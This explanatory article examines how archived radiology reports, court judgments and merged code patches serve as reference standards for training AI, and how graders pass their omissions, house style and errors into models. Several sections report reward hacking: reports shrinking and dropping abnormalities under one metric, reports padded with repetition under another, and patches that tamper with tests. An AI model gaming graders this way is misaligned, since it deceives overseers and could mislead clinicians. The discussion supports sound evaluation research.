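# Inherited flaws when archived professional records become the reference standard for AI training

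## Archived professional records and why developers train on them

Doctors, judges and programmers write a great deal at work, and their employers keep most of it. An *archived record* is a text or decision that a professional produced for ordinary work and that someone then stored. Developers use these records to train and test AI systems, though nobody wrote them for that purpose. For example, they give a model an X-ray and treat the radiologist's report as the correct description, or they give it a software bug and treat the programmers' fix as the correct repair. The model can then learn to reproduce the record's errors, omissions and peculiarities. How much of this it learns depends on why the professional wrote the record, how the training method uses it, and whether anyone checks it first.

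### Three records and their writers

A radiology report is a radiologist's written reading of an image such as a chest X-ray. It usually has a section of findings and a shorter section of conclusions, called the impression. The radiologist writes for the physician who ordered the image. The report can leave a lot out because that physician has examined the patient, and the radiologist often has the reason for the examination and a recent X-ray for comparison. The main pressure is time, since a radiologist reads many images in a shift and often dictates into a template. An insurer may also read the report, or a lawyer if something goes wrong. For training, a developer pairs the report with the image.

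Judges have heavy caseloads, and they write a judgment to settle a dispute between particular parties and to give reasons that will hold up if one of them appeals. The judgment omits or only briefly mentions most of the hearing, the witnesses' evidence and the lawyers' submissions. A developer who wants a model to predict or draft decisions typically uses the judgment's statement of facts as the input and its outcome as the correct answer. This is awkward because the judge already knew the outcome when choosing which facts to state.

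The last example comes from software. A programmer proposes a change to a project's code, colleagues comment on it, often line by line, and a maintainer with authority over the project merges it into the official version. The change usually comes with tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check the results. The programmer writes for reviewers who know the project's habits, and some of the reviewers' comments make sense only to the two people involved. Everyone works under release deadlines, and many people in open-source projects are volunteers. An AI developer gives the model the code from before the change and a description of the problem, and uses the merged change as the reference solution, or *gold patch*. Developers can also use the same archive for a different task, in which the model sees the change and has to write the review.

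The professionals who wrote these records were answering different questions from the one a developer later asks. A radiologist, for example, was telling a colleague what mattered for one patient's treatment, not describing everything visible in the image.

### References, rewards and graders

A *reference* is the text, label or test that someone compares a model's output against. For one chest X-ray, it might be the report in the hospital's files. A *reference standard* is the source of references that a project treats as correct. If a project takes all its references from one hospital's reports, those reports are its reference standard, even if some of them contain errors.

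Developers train on references in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train the model to give high probability to the reference text itself. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words (strictly, to tokens, which are words or pieces of words). Given an X-ray *x* and a report made up of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the model to increase

log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

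Each term is the log-probability of the radiologist's actual next word, given the image and the words before it. The standard form of the method weights every word equally, so the name of a disease counts no more than a word in a stock closing phrase.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, and each gets a *reward*, a number that the training method tries to increase by making well-rewarded outputs more likely. With the code change, the model might write its own patch and receive 1 if all the project's tests pass and 0 if any fail. The *grader* is the rule, test suite or model that compares the output with the reference and issues the reward. It is the test suite in the code example, and for a court case it could be a rule that checks whether the predicted winner is the party that won. A free-text radiology report is harder to grade, and the developer has to choose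 a similarity measure or have a second model compare the output with the reference.

A grader can check much less than the task requires. AI Engineer, a site for software developers, gives the example of a request to fix how a program exports spreadsheet data. A proper fix might have to preserve the column order, handle commas inside the data and leave the public interface unchanged. A grader that checks only whether a file appears would reward completing an easier task.

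*Label noise* means differences between the references in a dataset and the correct answers. If a radiologist overlooked a small fracture, the report enters the dataset without it, and a model that detects the fracture disagrees with the reference. The term fits best when each case has a short label and one right answer. It is harder to apply to whole texts, because two good radiologists will describe the same X-ray in different words, and neither report is noise. A crude grader may still penalise a model for wording its report like one radiologist's when the dataset contains the other's.

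### Why archives are attractive

Developers train on archived professional records because the archives are large and somebody else has already paid for the writing. A big hospital has years of images, each with a report attached. Many courts publish their judgments, and open-source projects keep their merged changes and the discussion around them. To commission the same material, a developer would have to pay radiologists, lawyers and programmers by the hour. Archives also contain real cases that qualified people handled when something depended on the result, while commissioned cases would be invented or staged.

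The supply of public text is also running down. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of around 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used all of it. The article adds that private code is appealing because a repository's history contains false starts, reviewers' warnings about faults and tickets that explain strange workarounds, whereas a finished public library shows only what working software looks like. In December 2025 the AI training company Turing announced Project Lazarus, a programme to buy complete repositories, design documents, testing logs and internal wikis from defunct startups. Turing argued in its newsletter that existing datasets "fail to capture the texture of real work".

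Of these reasons for training on archived records, the author's qualifications deserve the most caution. A medical licence is decent evidence of a doctor's competence, but weaker evidence that a particular sentence is reliable when the doctor dictated it in a hurry for a colleague who already knew the patient.

### The trade in workplace archives

In 2026, demand for records of real work created an open market. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data*, published in April, describes how cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets from the task tracker Jira for "hundreds of thousands of dollars" as it closed. It worked on the closure with SimpleClosure, a startup that helps companies shut down. According to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which summarises the Forbes report, SimpleClosure had processed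 nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* adds that founders had recovered over $1 million in total. If the total was close to $1 million, the average deal brought in little more than $10,000, and cielo24's was far from typical.

By October the number of deals had passed 150, and SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Code or data was now part of 47 per cent of the company's deals. One founder of a failed crypto startup received roughly $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace files.

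Companies that are still operating also get offers. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), reports that the AI data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal data of Warmly, a startup that had announced its sale to HubSpot eight days earlier. Warmly's founder refused. Protege, a broker that vets such data, handled at least $100 million in data deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) gives one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, but those figures come from brokers' sales pitches and are weak evidence of what anyone has paid.

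The largest known sale followed the collapse of Spirit Airlines. Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data with a $10 million bid, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. Early reports described about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. A later court filing, cited by SmarterArticles, lists about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million other files. By the later count, Google paid less than half a cent per item.

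A judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026, after Google agreed to exclude employees' health data, drug and alcohol test results, and safety and disciplinary records (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The deal also requires the removal of identifying details and a review of the result by an independent assessor. Lawmakers in Washington state want to go further, with a bill that would prohibit the sale of even de-identified workplace records (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). The deal's protections matter to employees, but they also leave gaps in the archive. For example, Google may receive a thread about a safety incident without the report it discusses.

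Outsiders can't easily tell how much the data helps because, according to Newsroom America's summary, no company has released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. The prices show only what buyers expect to gain.

### Practice setting and answer key

Most reporting on this trade describes archives as places for AI agents to practise. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software as an employee would. Surge AI, for example, buys data to build what it calls reinforcement-learning gyms, simulated workplaces where agents attempt tasks and receive rewards. Epoch AI, which interviewed people in the field, lists navigating the sales software Salesforce, filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets among the kinds of task that are becoming more common.

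Using an archive as a practice setting is different from using it as an answer key. In a case from 财联社, a ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the final solution, and the code repository holds a related change. A developer could use this archive as a practice setting by copying the mailbox, the chat and the broken code into a simulation, letting an agent work on the ticket, and having the grader check whether the employee can log in at the end. The agent may find a better repair than the engineers did and still earn the full reward.

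The developer could instead have the grader score the agent's email and code by how closely they match what the engineers wrote. Only this use makes the record a reference standard. If the engineers patched over the fault without removing its cause, an agent that does the same scores well, and one that removes the cause may score badly.

The same untidiness can therefore be useful where agents practise and harmful in the standard used to judge their work. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells AI labs a mock holding company for agents to practise in, told Forbes that "noise in the real-world environments is required to accurately test models". That is plausible for a practice setting, since real inboxes are full of contradictory and outdated messages and an agent has to cope with them. But it doesn't justify rewarding an agent for writing such messages itself. Landymore asks whether the practices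 of a company that went out of business are the best preparation for success in business. A failed company's inbox may be a good place to practise, but its decisions are a doubtful standard for judging an agent's work.

Developers often combine the two uses. With the merged code change, the repository before the change is the setting, and the gold patch and its tests are the key. Sellers' descriptions do not specify which use a buyer intends. SimpleClosure lists both AI labs and builders of reinforcement-learning environments among its buyers, and an archive sold to either could be used in either way.

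A project at OpenAI comes closer to using past work as an answer key. In January 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* described company documents in which OpenAI asks contractors for real assignments from current or earlier jobs. Each assignment includes the request from a manager or colleague and the deliverable, which is the file the contractor produced in response. One example pairs a request for a two-page plan of a week's yacht trip to the Bahamas with the itinerary the contractor had made for a real client. OpenAI also accepts examples made up for the project, which are not archived records.

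The documents WIRED saw describe measuring models, and the project appears to aim at establishing a human baseline. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the purpose is also training, though it relies on WIRED's reporting. A baseline is less strict than an answer key, because a judge comparing two itineraries can prefer the model's. The human file becomes the reference standard once the model's work is judged by how closely it resembles that file. The model then loses marks for leaving out a restaurant that the client had mentioned only on the phone.

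### The flaws to follow

When an archived record serves as the answer key, four kinds of flaw can pass from it into training:

- Missing context. The writer relied on something that the model never receives, such as an earlier X-ray, a witness's testimony or a conversation between two programmers.
- Institutional style and local conventions. *Institutional style* is the templates, phrases and ordering usual in one hospital, court, firm or software project. A *local convention* is a rule that a competent outsider could not infer from the task, for instance that a project's error messages must follow a particular pattern.
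- Defensive wording, meaning qualifications that the writer added for self-protection and that do not inform the reader. A radiologist who sees no sign of a disease may still write that the image cannot exclude it.
- Wrong or disputed content, such as an overlooked fracture, a merged change that introduced a new bug, or a judgment in a case that another judge would have decided the other way.

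## How an archived text is turned into a reward

A flaw in an archived record affects a model only if the training method measures it. A radiologist's phrase "cannot exclude" matters when the model has to reproduce the sentence, but may not when a grader only counts diseases. Developers turn a record into a training signal in five main ways. They can raise the likelihood the model assigns to the reference text, score an output's similarity to that text, compare facts extracted from both, run the tests that came with an archived code change, or have another model judge the output.

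### Likelihood of the reference

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the archived report, using the sum of log-probabilities given in the previous section. The model writes no reports during this training, so nobody has to build a grader.

This route lets through every kind of flaw, because the loss doesn't depend on whether a word is true or useful. It also favours common wording. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* that it teaches models to copy frequent terms and stock sentences and to overlook rare but important findings such as tumours and fractures. The method doesn't ignore these findings altogether, since a rare word lowers the sum a lot when the model gives it a low probability, but stock phrases supply most of the sum's terms in nearly every report.

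### Group relative policy optimization

The other four routes give a number to each output that the model writes. Many projects turn those numbers into training updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model writes several outputs for the same case, and the grader gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. Each output then receives an *advantage*:

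*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an output with a negative one. To keep these changes small, the method gives no further credit once a token's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, and it adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a frozen earlier copy.

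Suppose an X-ray shows a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The archived report says, "A small left pleural effusion cannot be excluded. Clinical correlation is recommended." The model writes four reports, and a grader rewards each one according to its similarity to that text. In this example, the made-up rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.224.

| Model's report | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
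|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion." | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| "Small left pleural effusion is likely." | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| "Possible small left pleural effusion. Correlate clinically." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| "Small left pleural effusion cannot be excluded. Clinical correlation is recommended." | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

Training lowers the probability of the first report the most, even though that report states the correct finding plainly. The calculation does not use the image. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others for the same prompt.

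Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68 would produce the same four advantages. So when all the reports in a group agree about the disease and differ only in phrasing, GRPO makes those small differences count as much as a large difference in diagnosis would.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that case. Lu and colleagues found equal rewards in 35.5 per cent of groups when they drew on all their training images. The share fell to 16.9 per cent when they favoured images for which the model's own reports differed on the diagnosis.

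### Copying a habit and maximising a score

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning treat a habit in the archive differently. Suppose a hospital's radiologists end 70 per cent of their reports with "clinical correlation is recommended", and nothing in the images indicates which ones. Let *q* be the probability that the model adds the phrase. The average log-likelihood of that choice is

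0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = 0.7. A model that fits the archive well adds the phrase about as often as the radiologists did.

Suppose that a similarity grader gives 0.8 when the output and the reference agree about the phrase and 0.5 when they disagree. Adding the phrase earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 on average, and leaving it out earns 0.59. If the model adds the phrase with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.59 + 0.12*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. Maximising reward therefore pushes the model to include in every report a phrase that only most of the archived reports contain. It would also push the model to drop a useful phrase that only 30 per cent of them contained.

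In practice the contrast is less sharp. GRPO's penalty for drifting and the end of training usually stop the model before it reaches the extreme. A fine-tuned model can also exaggerate a habit if its users always take the most probable next word, since a phrase with a 70 per cent probability then appears every time. But reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, lets the developer choose a grader that ignores the phrase.

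### Text similarity

A similarity grader takes the model's text and the reference and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. BLEU and GLEU count short runs of words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore compares words using a language model's internal representations, so a near-synonym gets some credit. All four metrics reward the reference's phrasing along with its content.

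The best-known use of this route on code is Meta's *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025). The team copied 4.6 million software repositories, filtered their history down to about 11 million merged changes, and selected changes that fixed a described bug. Their model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, received the bug description and the full text of the relevant files, and wrote a patch. A wrongly formatted answer received a reward of −1. For any other answer, the reward was its similarity to the gold patch. A standard Python function computed this similarity as 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the total length of the matching stretches of text and *T* is the combined length of the two patches.

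Computing this reward doesn't require running the code, which makes it practical for millions of old changes. But a working repair that takes a different approach may score low because it shares little text with the gold patch, while a near copy with one comparison reversed may score 0.99 and leave the bug in place. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may keep the model from exploring repairs that work equally well.

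They also tried a stricter version, which gave 1 for an exact match with the gold patch and 0 otherwise. The average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because there are many ways to write most repairs and the model almost never produced the archived one. The continuous version repaired more bugs. This makes sense under GRPO, which learns from differences in reward within a group. Similarities of 0.3 to 0.6 let it rank four attempts that would all score zero under the strict version.

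The trained model solved 41.0 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people had checked. At the time, this was the best result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. To reach it, the system wrote 500 patches for each issue and used tests to help choose one. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6 per cent.

In a simpler comparison, each model got the right files and one attempt. The reinforcement-learning model repaired 34.8 per cent of the bugs, a supervised model 29.6 per cent and the original Llama 5.4 per cent. The original trailed mostly because only 12.2 per cent of its answers had the correct format. The 5.2-point gap between the two trained models is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the supervised model learned from synthetic explanations and edits based on the same changes, mixed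 with other data. Still, the results show that similarity to old patches is a good enough proxy to improve a model's repairs.

Wei and colleagues also introduced a flaw through the way they used the archive. In early experiments, the input contained only the files the programmers had changed, so the model learned to edit every file it received. They corrected this by adding related files the programmers had not changed.

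Later work moved away from comparing text directly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of NVIDIA models, kept the gold patch as the reference but had a language model judge the similarity. This worked better than textual similarity, which was unreliable below 0.5, probably because a low score could mean either a wrong patch or a different valid one.

### Extracted facts

A grader can ignore much of the phrasing by first reducing both texts to facts. For chest X-rays, a classifier named CheXbert reads a report and fills in 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture and pleural effusion. RadGraph extracts a finer structure of findings, body parts and the relations between them. The grader then computes *precision*, the share of the output's facts that also appear in the reference, and *recall*, the share of the reference's facts that appear in the output. It usually combines them as

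F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This removes much of the institutional style, but the reference's errors and omissions remain. Suppose a patient has an effusion, a collapsed area of lung and a fracture, but the radiologist overlooked the fracture. A model that reports the effusion and the fracture has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.5. If it drops the fracture, its precision rises to 1 and its F1 to 0.67, so it is rewarded for leaving out a true finding.

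Hedges in the archived text can also affect the reward, depending on how the developer converts them into labels. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts uncertain findings as positive and unmentioned ones as negative. If the classifier marks "pneumonia cannot be excluded" as uncertain, the grader rewards the model for reporting pneumonia. The method lets a user shift the balance between precision and recall, for example towards recall in a screening programme where a missed disease is the main worry, but this doesn't change either labelling rule.

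Facts outside the label set do not count toward the score. In one of Chen and colleagues' example cases, the reference mentions scoliosis, a curved spine, and the model's report omits it. Scoliosis is not among CheXbert's 14 labels, so the omission did not affect the clinical part of the reward.

Some developers weight the facts by their importance. Du and colleagues use the reward

Σ *w*꜀ (TP꜀ − FN꜀ − FP꜀),

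where, for each condition *c*, TP is 1 if the output and the reference both report it, FN is 1 if only the reference does, FP is 1 if only the output does, and the weight *w* is larger for dangerous conditions such as a collapsed lung. This makes sense if the reference is right. If the radiologist missed a collapsed lung, a model that reports it loses more than it would for a trivial disagreement. Another part of the same reward needs no reference. It gives 1 if every disease in the report's impression also appears in its findings, and 0 otherwise. That catches contradictions, although an impression that names no disease at all passes automatically.

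#### Four rewards for the same model

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of reward matters. They started with RadVLM, a chest X-ray model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with GRPO, sampling eight reports per image. They compared BERTScore, GLEU, RadGraph-F1 and RadCliQ as rewards. RadCliQ combines RadGraph-F1, CheXbert similarity, BERTScore and BLEU, using weights its designers fitted to radiologists' judgments. In the table, higher scores are better, and GREEN is a score from a language model that compares the generated report with the archived one.

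| Reward used in training | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 53.3 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 59.2 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 61.6 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 59.2 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

The reports shrank to less than half their original length when RadGraph-F1 was the reward, and every other score got worse. Gundersen and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, raising the reward without doing the task better. It probably happened because a few stock statements about a normal heart and clear lungs match many references. A second version of the CheXbert score, which gives rare conditions as much weight as common ones, fell from 30.5 to 18.4, as one would expect if the model had stopped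 mentioning most abnormalities.

The model trained on RadGraph-F1 scored lower on RadGraph-F1 than the models trained on the other three rewards. This may be partly because the training reward was a stricter variant of the measure than the one used for testing. The result therefore applies to one implementation and doesn't show that extracted facts always make a bad reward. Training on RadCliQ, which also includes RadGraph-F1, improved every measure.

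The improvement in GREEN was encouraging because GREEN was not one of the rewards, so it can detect a model that exploits the grader. But GREEN compares the output with the same archived reports, so it can't show whether the model has learned the radiologists' mistakes.

#### Copied phrases and rare findings

GRPO gives all the tokens in a report the same advantage, so "there is" gets as much credit as "effusion". Lu and colleagues designed a method named DEER to change this. Its reward is the F1 score on CheXbert's labels, plus a small amount of BLEU in a later phase of training. DEER multiplies each token's advantage by a weight, which is larger for the words that most affect CheXbert's detection of the diseases in the reference. To check the weights, they masked the top tenth of words, which changed 32.7 per cent of the diagnostic labels, compared with 16.4 per cent when they masked words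 at random.

On MIMIC-CXR, a large public archive of chest X-rays and reports from one hospital, F1 rose from 0.385 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.516 with DEER. Some rise was expected, since F1 was also the reward. In the reinforcement-learning phase, DEER used only a fifth of the images but matched the F1 of a version that used all of them. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that data quality matters more than quantity. Other measures support that conclusion less, because the full-data version scored higher than DEER on GREEN (0.311 against 0.258) and on RadGraph-F1.

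The evidence on mixing rewards is weaker. Training on F1 alone gave an F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 score of 0.046. Adding BLEU from the start gave an F1 of 0.510 and a BLEU-4 score of 0.081, and adding it only in the second phase gave 0.516 and 0.097. Lu and colleagues conclude that a mixed reward makes the model sacrifice accuracy for style. The order of training clearly affected the wording, but F1 was only 0.004 to 0.006 lower when BLEU was added from the start, a difference too small to establish much about accuracy.

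A test on another archive better indicates how much style a model has absorbed. PromptMRG, an earlier supervised model, matched the wording of the MIMIC-CXR reports more closely than DEER did, with a BLEU-4 of 0.112 against 0.097. On reports from a source that neither model had trained on, PromptMRG's score fell to 0.098, while DEER scored 0.119. The two models differ in other ways too, but the reversal is consistent with PromptMRG having learned more of the MIMIC-CXR hospital's phrasing.

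DEER gives extra weight to words that point to diseases in the reference, so it helps with rare findings that the radiologist recorded but not with those the radiologist missed. An overlooked fracture gets no extra weight, and a model that reports it still loses precision.

### Hidden tests from the merged change

With code, the grader can check what the output does. A developer takes the tests that came with the merged change, hides them from the model and runs them on the model's patch. *Fail-to-pass* tests reproduce the bug, so they fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. *Pass-to-pass* tests check that existing features still work. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a patch must pass every test of both kinds to earn a reward of 1.

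The wording of the gold patch doesn't directly affect this reward, so a repair that differs from it can earn full marks. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends tests as the main reward for software repair whenever they are available, with similarity only as a supplement. For describing code in words, where there is nothing to run, it recommends similarity as the main reward. Developers who train models to write review comments face much the same problem, since a test suite can't run a comment.

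The tests check only what the programmers chose to check. If they tested only the common case, a patch that fails on rare ones still gets a reward of 1, which is a *false positive*. If a test expects a particular function name or error message that the bug report never mentioned, a correct patch gets 0, which is a *false negative*. Such tests have turned up even in SWE-bench Verified, which people had checked.

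Pass-or-fail rewards are also coarse. If one patch in a group of four passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and gives each of the others −0.58, however close they came to passing. If all four pass, the model learns nothing about which is cleaner or safer. *SWE-RM* (2025) makes this objection and adds that the reward can only be as good as the test suite. It also notes that the developers of several recent coding models, including Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5, adopted this kind of feedback.

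One response is to let the model revise its work during training. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the model receives the result of a selected test, but not the test's source code, and tries again. The full official suite then evaluates the final patch. A missing patch, or one that tampers with the tests, earns 0. A valid patch that fails the selected test earns 0.1, even if it passes the official suite. In a variant where a model wrote the selected test, a correct patch could therefore lose most of its reward because of a mistake in that test.

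### Model judges and rubrics

The most flexible grader is another language model. It reads the output and the reference and returns a score, so it can accept a paraphrase that a word-matching measure would penalise. GREEN uses a language model to count the findings that match the reference and the clinically significant errors, then divides the number of matches by the total of both.

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that training a model on this score can make its reports too long. A chest X-ray model wrote four reports for each image, GREEN was used to pick the best and the worst, and the model was trained to prefer the best. This method is simpler than GRPO but also compares outputs for the same case. With the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4.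 Most of the added text was repetition.

A report could score higher under GREEN's formula by repeating correct findings. A report with two matches and two errors scores 0.5. If it repeats both correct findings and the judge counts them again, it has four matches and two errors and scores 0.67.

Hein and colleagues proposed correcting GREEN by dividing it by the ratio of the output's length to the reference's whenever the output is longer. A report twice as long as the reference then needs twice the GREEN score to get the same corrected score as a report of the reference's length. When they used the corrected score to choose the training settings, the average length fell to 68.7 words. However, the correction also makes the length of the radiologist's report part of the standard, so a thorough report loses marks if the archived one was terse because the radiologist was busy.

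The problem also depended on the starting model. A newer model's reports averaged 46.8 words before training and 60.9 after training on reports selected using GREEN, close to the radiologists' average. Selecting reports by GREEN, the more clinical metric, led to higher CheXbert scores than selecting by BERTScore for the newer model, but lower scores for the older one.

Results from outside medicine are mixed too. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) compared rewards for a model that writes explanations for learners. A small model that scored similarity of meaning worked better than ROUGE, and adding ROUGE to it slightly reduced quality. A large language model acting as judge, though more capable, did worse than the small model and gave less stable results.

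In software, some developers use a judge to avoid running tests. *SWE-World* (2026) has a model read the patch and the tests, predict the test report, and then give a reward of 1 or 0. Any fault in the tests still affects the reward, and the model can add errors by predicting the result wrongly. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) trains a judge to assess patches by reasoning about the code, much as a human reviewer does. But its training labels came from running tests on 14,628 patches, so the judge learned to predict the results of those tests, including any wrong ones.

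A developer can also turn the reference into a *rubric*, a list of points that a good output should contain, and have the judge check them one at a time. The reward is the weighted share of points that the output meets. For a court case, the points might include the outcome and the main legal issues. The quality of the rubric depends on which parts of the archived text become points. The hedged report on the pleural effusion could produce two points, that the output mentions a possible small left effusion and that it recommends clinical correlation. The plain report, "Small left pleural effusion", would score 1/2. If a radiologist removes the second point, the same report scores 1.

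## References that depend on information the model never sees

A radiologist compares today's X-ray with last month's and writes "unchanged from the prior study". A developer then pairs that sentence with today's X-ray alone. The sentence is true, but nothing in the image supports it, so a model can reproduce it only by guessing.

### A hidden variable

Let *x* be the input that the model receives, *y* the reference, and *z* whatever else the writer knew. The writer chose the words in light of both *x* and *z*, but the training data contain only *x* and *y*. Supervised fine-tuning therefore teaches the model

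p(*y* | *x*) = the sum over *z* of p(*z* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

This is an average over everything the writer might have known, weighted by how likely each possibility is given the input. The input can contain clues about *z*. For example, a patient with a chest tube has probably had earlier X-rays, so a model can learn that comparisons are common in such cases. But it can't learn from today's image whether this patient's lungs looked the same last month. More training data don't help, because they only make the estimate of the average more precise.

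Reinforcement learning turns the average into a bet. Suppose that "unchanged from the prior study" appears in 30 per cent of the references, and nothing in the images indicates which ones. Including the phrase earns 0.2 when the reference contains it and costs 0.05 when it doesn't. The expected gain is

0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.025.

Leaving the phrase out earns nothing, and with these payoffs, including it raises the expected reward whenever more than 20 per cent of the references contain it. Here 30 per cent do, so a model that maximises reward includes the phrase in every report, agreeing with the radiologist only by luck and disagreeing 70 per cent of the time. The similarity grader in the previous section would have the opposite effect, because it also rewards correctly leaving a phrase out.

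If the model also received the earlier scan and could tell from it when the radiologist would use the phrase, it would include the phrase only in those cases and gain 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per report. Without that scan, the model does best by never using the phrase once the penalty for a wrong inclusion exceeds about 0.086. This is the right behaviour given what the model can see, but it doesn't help the model report real changes.

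GRPO doesn't always follow this arithmetic, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If the reports in a group differ only in this phrase, a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.05 produce equally large advantages. Training then discourages the phrase, because it lowers the reward in 70 per cent of groups and raises it in 30 per cent. But sampled reports usually differ in many other ways. When those differences account for most of the spread in rewards, the sizes of the gain and the loss matter again, and training encourages the phrase.

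### Comparisons with scans that were missing from the input

Radiologists often refer to earlier scans in their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords that indicate a comparison and found at least one in 76.3 per cent of reports. "Unchanged" appeared in 28.5 per cent, close to the rate in the worked example, and "stable" in 19.0 per cent. The 76.3 per cent figure is somewhat too high because the keyword "change" also picks up phrases such as "degenerative changes", which describe a condition rather than a comparison.

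Models trained on these reports invented comparisons with scans they had never received. Ramesh and colleagues tried to prevent this by editing the reference reports. They first edited 103 by hand as examples for two automatic methods. In one method, a classifier flagged sentences that mentioned an earlier scan and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, a model, GILBERT, labelled each word "keep" or "remove". GILBERT came closer to the hand edits, with an F1 of 0.84 against 0.56, though the test used only about a fifth of the 103 reports. It was also cheaper, since rewriting the flagged sentences in the whole archive with GPT-3 would have cost an estimated $16,560.

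The team ran GILBERT on all 226,759 reports to produce an edited archive, now known as CXR-PRO. The number of keywords fell 68 per cent, from 259,376 to 82,074. The team then retrained a system that builds a report by retrieving existing reports or sentences that fit the image. To test it, a radiologist and two medical students removed or rewrote the comparisons in a separate set of reports.

Training on the edited archive improved every score, but only slightly. The best BERTScore rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351, and the best RadGraph-F1 from 0.1083 to 0.1112. The BERTScore gain is 0.006 in absolute terms and 2.57 per cent in relative terms, though the abstract calls the 2.57 per cent "absolute". Ramesh and colleagues also report far fewer invented comparisons in the output, but their main scores measure similarity to the edited references and don't count comparisons directly.

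Deleting words can damage a reference. GILBERT left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." In one report, the radiologist had written that an abnormality might result from radiation treatment, but that recurrent cancer could not be excluded. GILBERT deleted the harmless explanation and kept the warning about cancer. Some sentences can't be repaired from the text alone. A reader can't tell from "Heart size is stable" whether the heart is enlarged, so someone has to look at the image to write a replacement.

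A later experiment suggests that fine-tuning a model on cleaner references may not be enough. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, started with a model that mentioned earlier scans in 51.6 per cent of its reports. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 references. After supervised fine-tuning on the edited references, the rate was 56.0 per cent. Preference training, which raises the probability of the edited report relative to the original, reduced it to between 20.9 and 27.4 per cent, depending on the settings, and cut the average number of lines mentioning an earlier scan by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8.

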